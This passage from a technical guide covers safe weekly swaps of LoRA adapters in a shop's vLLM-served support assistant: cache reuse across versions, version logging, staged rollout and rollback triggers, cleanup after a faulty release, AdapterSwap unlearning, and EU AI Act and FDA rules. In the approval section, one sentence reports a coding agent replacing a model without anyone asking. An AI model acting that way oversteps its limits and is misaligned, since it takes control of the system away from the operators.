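4. Let running conversations finish on version 11, or move them.
5. Make sure that version 12 doesn't reuse computation stored under version 11.
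6. Record which version wrote each answer.
7. Keep version 11 loaded in case version 12 has to go.

MetaClaw avoids step 4 by swapping while its user is away, but a shop may have customers at any hour. It is usually better to finish open conversations on the old version, because version 12 might refuse a refund that version 11 promised. If version 11 is doing harm, however, the shop should immediately move its conversations to the new version or hand them to staff. The new version has to process each conversation it takes over again from the beginning.

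Updating all the weights is harder to manage because it overwrites the old version. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning*, written for training systems, describes three ways to handle answers in progress. The server can cut them off, finish them before the update, or pause them and continue with the new weights. Paused answers then begin with one version and end with another.

Most mistakes in a swap cause no error message:

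| Mistake | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 servers keeps version 11 | About 5% of answers come from the old version | A corrected error still turns up, at a twentieth of its old rate |
| Version 12 gets the ID number of an adapter that is already loaded | By default, the server ignores the new file | The fixed prompts get the same answers as before |
| The operator declares the wrong file format | Some kinds of model load the weights into the wrong places | The assistant writes nonsense from the first answer |
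| A conversation changes version without warning | Version 12 contradicts version 11 | Customers quote the assistant's own earlier answers back to it |
| Nobody records the version | The logs mix both versions | Staff can't tell which version caused a fault |

It is easy to miss a server because, according to vLLM, the operator has to pause and label each one separately when independent servers share the traffic. The ID problem arises because vLLM requires a unique number for each adapter but doesn't enforce this.

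A failed load is less dangerous with adapters than with full updates. vLLM loads a new adapter and checks its settings before removing the old one, so a broken file normally leaves the old version working. But vLLM's *Weight Transfer* warns that if a full update fails partway, the server holds a half-loaded model while its health check still passes. The fixed prompts in step 2 would catch this failure.

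### Old computation in the cache

A model calculates lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it processes, and it needs them again for every later token. The server caches them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that a new request can reuse them if it starts with the same text as an earlier request. This saves the shop a lot of computation because every conversation starts with the same standing instructions.

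An adapter usually changes the matrices that produce the keys and values. If version 12 reuses keys and values stored under version 11, the old weights have in effect processed the instructions and the new weights process the rest, a combination that no release test has covered.

vLLM finds stored blocks by a code calculated from their text, the text before them and a few extra details. For an adapter, the extra detail in the code of vLLM is its name, which doesn't change when its weights do. An operator who loads version 12 in place of version 11 under the same name, and doesn't clear the cache, therefore risks mixing the two. The problem could last a long time. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused longest, and the shop's customers use the standing instructions constantly.

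Giving each adapter version a new name prevents this. If the name has to stay the same, the operator can clear the cache or add a version-specific code, called a salt, to every request.

A post on vLLM's forum, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, describes what such a fault might look like. Requests with the same system prompt kept producing endless repetition, and a slight change to the prompt stopped it. The user only suspected the cache, but the shop could also try changing the first words of its instructions when it sees odd answers. If they disappear, the cache is a likely cause.

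Training systems often keep the old cache on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating the weights in the middle of answers, without clearing the cache, made training up to four times faster and didn't hurt accuracy. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. But those systems update after every training step, so consecutive versions are nearly identical, whereas the shop's adapters are a week of training apart. Clearing the cache once a week slows the shop's service only briefly.

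Activated LoRA, an adapter design, avoids the conflict for part of the text. The adapter takes effect only from a set point. The base model processes everything before that point, so the numbers stored for that earlier text stay valid after a swap. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) describes a modified vLLM that supports this design.

### Version records

Two adapter files can have the same name, so the record for each answer should include both the adapter's name and a checksum of the file, a short code that changes if the file does.

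For full weight updates, vLLM can label each part of an answer with the version of the weights that produced it. If the weights change after the 40th token, the record shows one version for the first 40 tokens and another for the rest. The operator chooses the labels and vLLM doesn't check them, so if the operator forgets to change the label after an update, vLLM records the new version's answers under the old version.

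Reinforcement learning also requires these records because, according to *Li²SAO* (2026), answers from much older versions can destabilise training. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes tagging each run with the version that produced it and the training step that may use it.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new adapter goes to a growing share of customers. Suppose the shop has 3,300 conversations a day and starts with 1% of them, or 33. A fault that affects one conversation in 20 has an 82% chance of occurring at least once on the first day, while a fault that affects one in 1,000 has a 3% chance. The first day is therefore likely to reveal only common faults, and only if staff read all 33 conversations.

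The share might then rise to 10%, 50% and finally 100%. Each customer should stay on one version throughout a stage, and some should stay on version 11 for comparison. If complaints rise for only one version, the adapter may be faulty, since an outside event such as a courier strike would increase complaints about both.

The shop should choose its rollback triggers before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. A serious event, such as giving out another customer's address, should trigger a rollback the first time staff confirm it.

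More common faults need a statistical trigger. If 2% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, the shop can expect 66 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 8. A trigger set at 91 complaints would cause a false alarm roughly once every year and a half. If the complaint rate rises to 3%, the trigger has about an 80% chance of firing each day. If the rate rises only to 2.2%, that chance is under 2%, so detecting small changes requires comparing complaint rates over weeks.

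Rolling back sends all requests to version 11 again and restores its prompt and tool settings. That can take seconds if version 11 is still loaded, whereas OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. A false alarm then does little harm beyond leaving the shop with last week's adapter for a few days. But if the newer release fixed something dangerous, rolling back would restore the danger, so the shop needs another fallback, such as sending the affected requests to staff.

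### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose version 12 wrongly tells customers they have 60 days to return goods. It goes live for everyone on Monday, and the shop rolls it back on Thursday.

By the time the shop rolls back to version 11, version 12 has already approved refunds, and the rollback doesn't undo them. The shop needs a list of every action version 12 took through its tools, so that staff can decide which ones to reverse. Some actions, such as sending an address to the wrong person, can't be reversed.

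Stored memories also survive a rollback. If version 12 saved a note that a customer has 60 days, version 11 will retrieve the note and may follow it. Unfinished conversations have the same problem because version 12's promise is still in the text that version 11 continues from. The notes therefore need version labels too, and staff should take over the affected conversations.

Version 12's answers also remain in the logs. It ran for three of the week's seven days, so if the shop picks 5,000 training examples evenly from that week, about 2,140 will come from version 12. An adapter trained on those examples could learn the 60-day rule again, even if training starts from version 11.

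Version records let the shop remove all of those examples, including the ones that look harmless, without throwing away the whole week's data or checking every example by hand.

The same answers can come back through replay. If the shop's archive of old examples holds 50,000 conversations, including those 2,140, each week's random sample of 5,000 will contain about 214 of them until someone removes them from the archive.

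Some of the damage from version 12 is logged under other versions. For example, a customer who spoke to version 12 on Tuesday might ask version 11 about "my 60 days" on Friday, and version 11 might agree. Filtering the logs for version 12 won't find that conversation, so the shop also has to search for the false 60-day rule. Version 12 may also have graded other versions' answers while it was live, so those scores could be wrong too. If the shop discovers the fault only after training versions 13 and 14 from version 12, it has to retrain those as well.

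### AdapterSwap: removing part of what a model learned

The shop could limit this retraining by splitting its data across several adapters. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman and Van Durme divided a collection of documents into groups and trained a separate adapter on each. For each request, a small statistical model picks the adapter whose documents are most similar to the request. To remove a document, the operator deletes it from its group and retrains only that group's adapter, which was up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on everything.

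Fleshman and Van Durme tested this with pages from 21 websites. They gave a model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half, before and after removing the page from the training data. The last column shows how often the system picked the right adapter.

| Base model (7 billion weights) | Perplexity before removal | Perplexity after removal | Right adapter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
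| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 77% |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 69% |
| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 81% |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 75% |

The models became clearly worse at completing the removed pages. The guarantee comes from the procedure, because the new adapter was never trained on those pages. The same division also lets the operator control access by preventing the system from choosing certain adapters for certain users.

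Choosing the wrong adapter in a fifth to a third of cases would be a serious weakness in a support assistant. Blending several adapters did not solve the problem. With Gemma, perplexity rose from 3.1 with the best-matching adapter alone to 588 with the best two blended.

The shop would also struggle to decide how to divide its data. With one adapter per week, it could remove a bad week easily, but the system would have little basis for choosing which adapter to use, because one week's refund questions look much like another's. Fleshman and Van Durme divided news articles by month, but they tested recall of the first month by using that month's adapter directly. Choosing is easier with one adapter per topic, but a bad week adds data to every topic, so the shop would have to retrain every adapter.

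The guarantee also covers only the documents themselves. If week 12's adapter generated answers that went into week 13's training data, deleting week 12's adapter does not remove its influence on week 13's adapter.

### How often to swap

Swapping more often shortens the life of known faults, but each swap can introduce a new one. Suppose a visible fault appears every ten days and spoils 100 conversations a day until the next swap. With a swap every T days, it waits T/2 days on average, which costs

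0.1 × 100 × T/2 = 5T

spoiled conversations a day. Suppose also that each swap has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden fault, which spoils 100 conversations a day and takes 30 days to find. That costs

0.01 × 100 × 30 / T = 30/T

a day. The total, 5T + 30/T, is lowest when T = √6, or about 2.4 days.

| Time between swaps | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total spoiled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
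| 5 hours | 1 | 144 | 145 |
| 1 day | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 2.4 days | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 days | 35 | 4 | 39 |
| 30 days | 150 | 1 | 151 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that each swap carries the same risk. If an adapter trained on half as much new data is half as likely to hide a fault, hidden faults do the same total harm at any pace, and faster is always better. The risk of a fault in the swapping procedure is probably fixed for each swap, while the risk of a fault in the data depends more on how much data there is. Nobody seems to have measured the balance between the two in a live service, so the table is not evidence against Cursor's five-hour cycle in particular.

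Frequent releases also make slow harm harder to trace. If a hidden fault goes unnoticed for 30 days, a service that releases weekly will have put out about four more versions, and one that releases every five hours about 144. If the operator has kept them all and has a prompt that reveals the fault, it can find where the fault began by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the start, and repeating. This takes at most eight tests for 144 versions, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Cleaning up is harder, because each of those versions may have been trained on its predecessors' answers.

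The shop can get most of the benefit of faster adapter updates by putting urgent corrections into the prompt within minutes and still updating the adapter weekly.

### Who may approve a swap

In a small team, the person who trained the adapter may also want to release it. A second person should check the release test and approve the exact file, identified by its checksum. Changes to the test or its pass marks need the same approval, or the trainer could get a failing adapter through by making the test easier. But anyone on duty should be able to roll back an adapter alone, since waiting for a manager usually does more harm than an unnecessary rollback.

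These rules work only if the servers enforce them. vLLM's documentation warns against enabling runtime adapter loading in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment. Anyone who can reach that function can change the assistant for every customer. NVIDIA tells operators to keep its equivalent function away from untrusted users.

Software with access to the servers needs limits too. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent had replaced a model without anyone asking it to.

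### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. A system that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but a shop's support assistant normally would not.

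High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A developer could therefore plan for weekly adapters, but would have to specify in advance what the adapters may change.

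These requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) both give these dates. The planned-change exception is outside the postponed sections, but it has little practical effect until developers need an assessment.

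The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear when a long series of small adapter updates would amount to such a change.

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

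Both procedures let a regulator or assessor judge a series of updates before any of them exists, so the judgment depends heavily on the planned tests. A plan should therefore limit both the loss in each update and the total loss relative to the version originally assessed.
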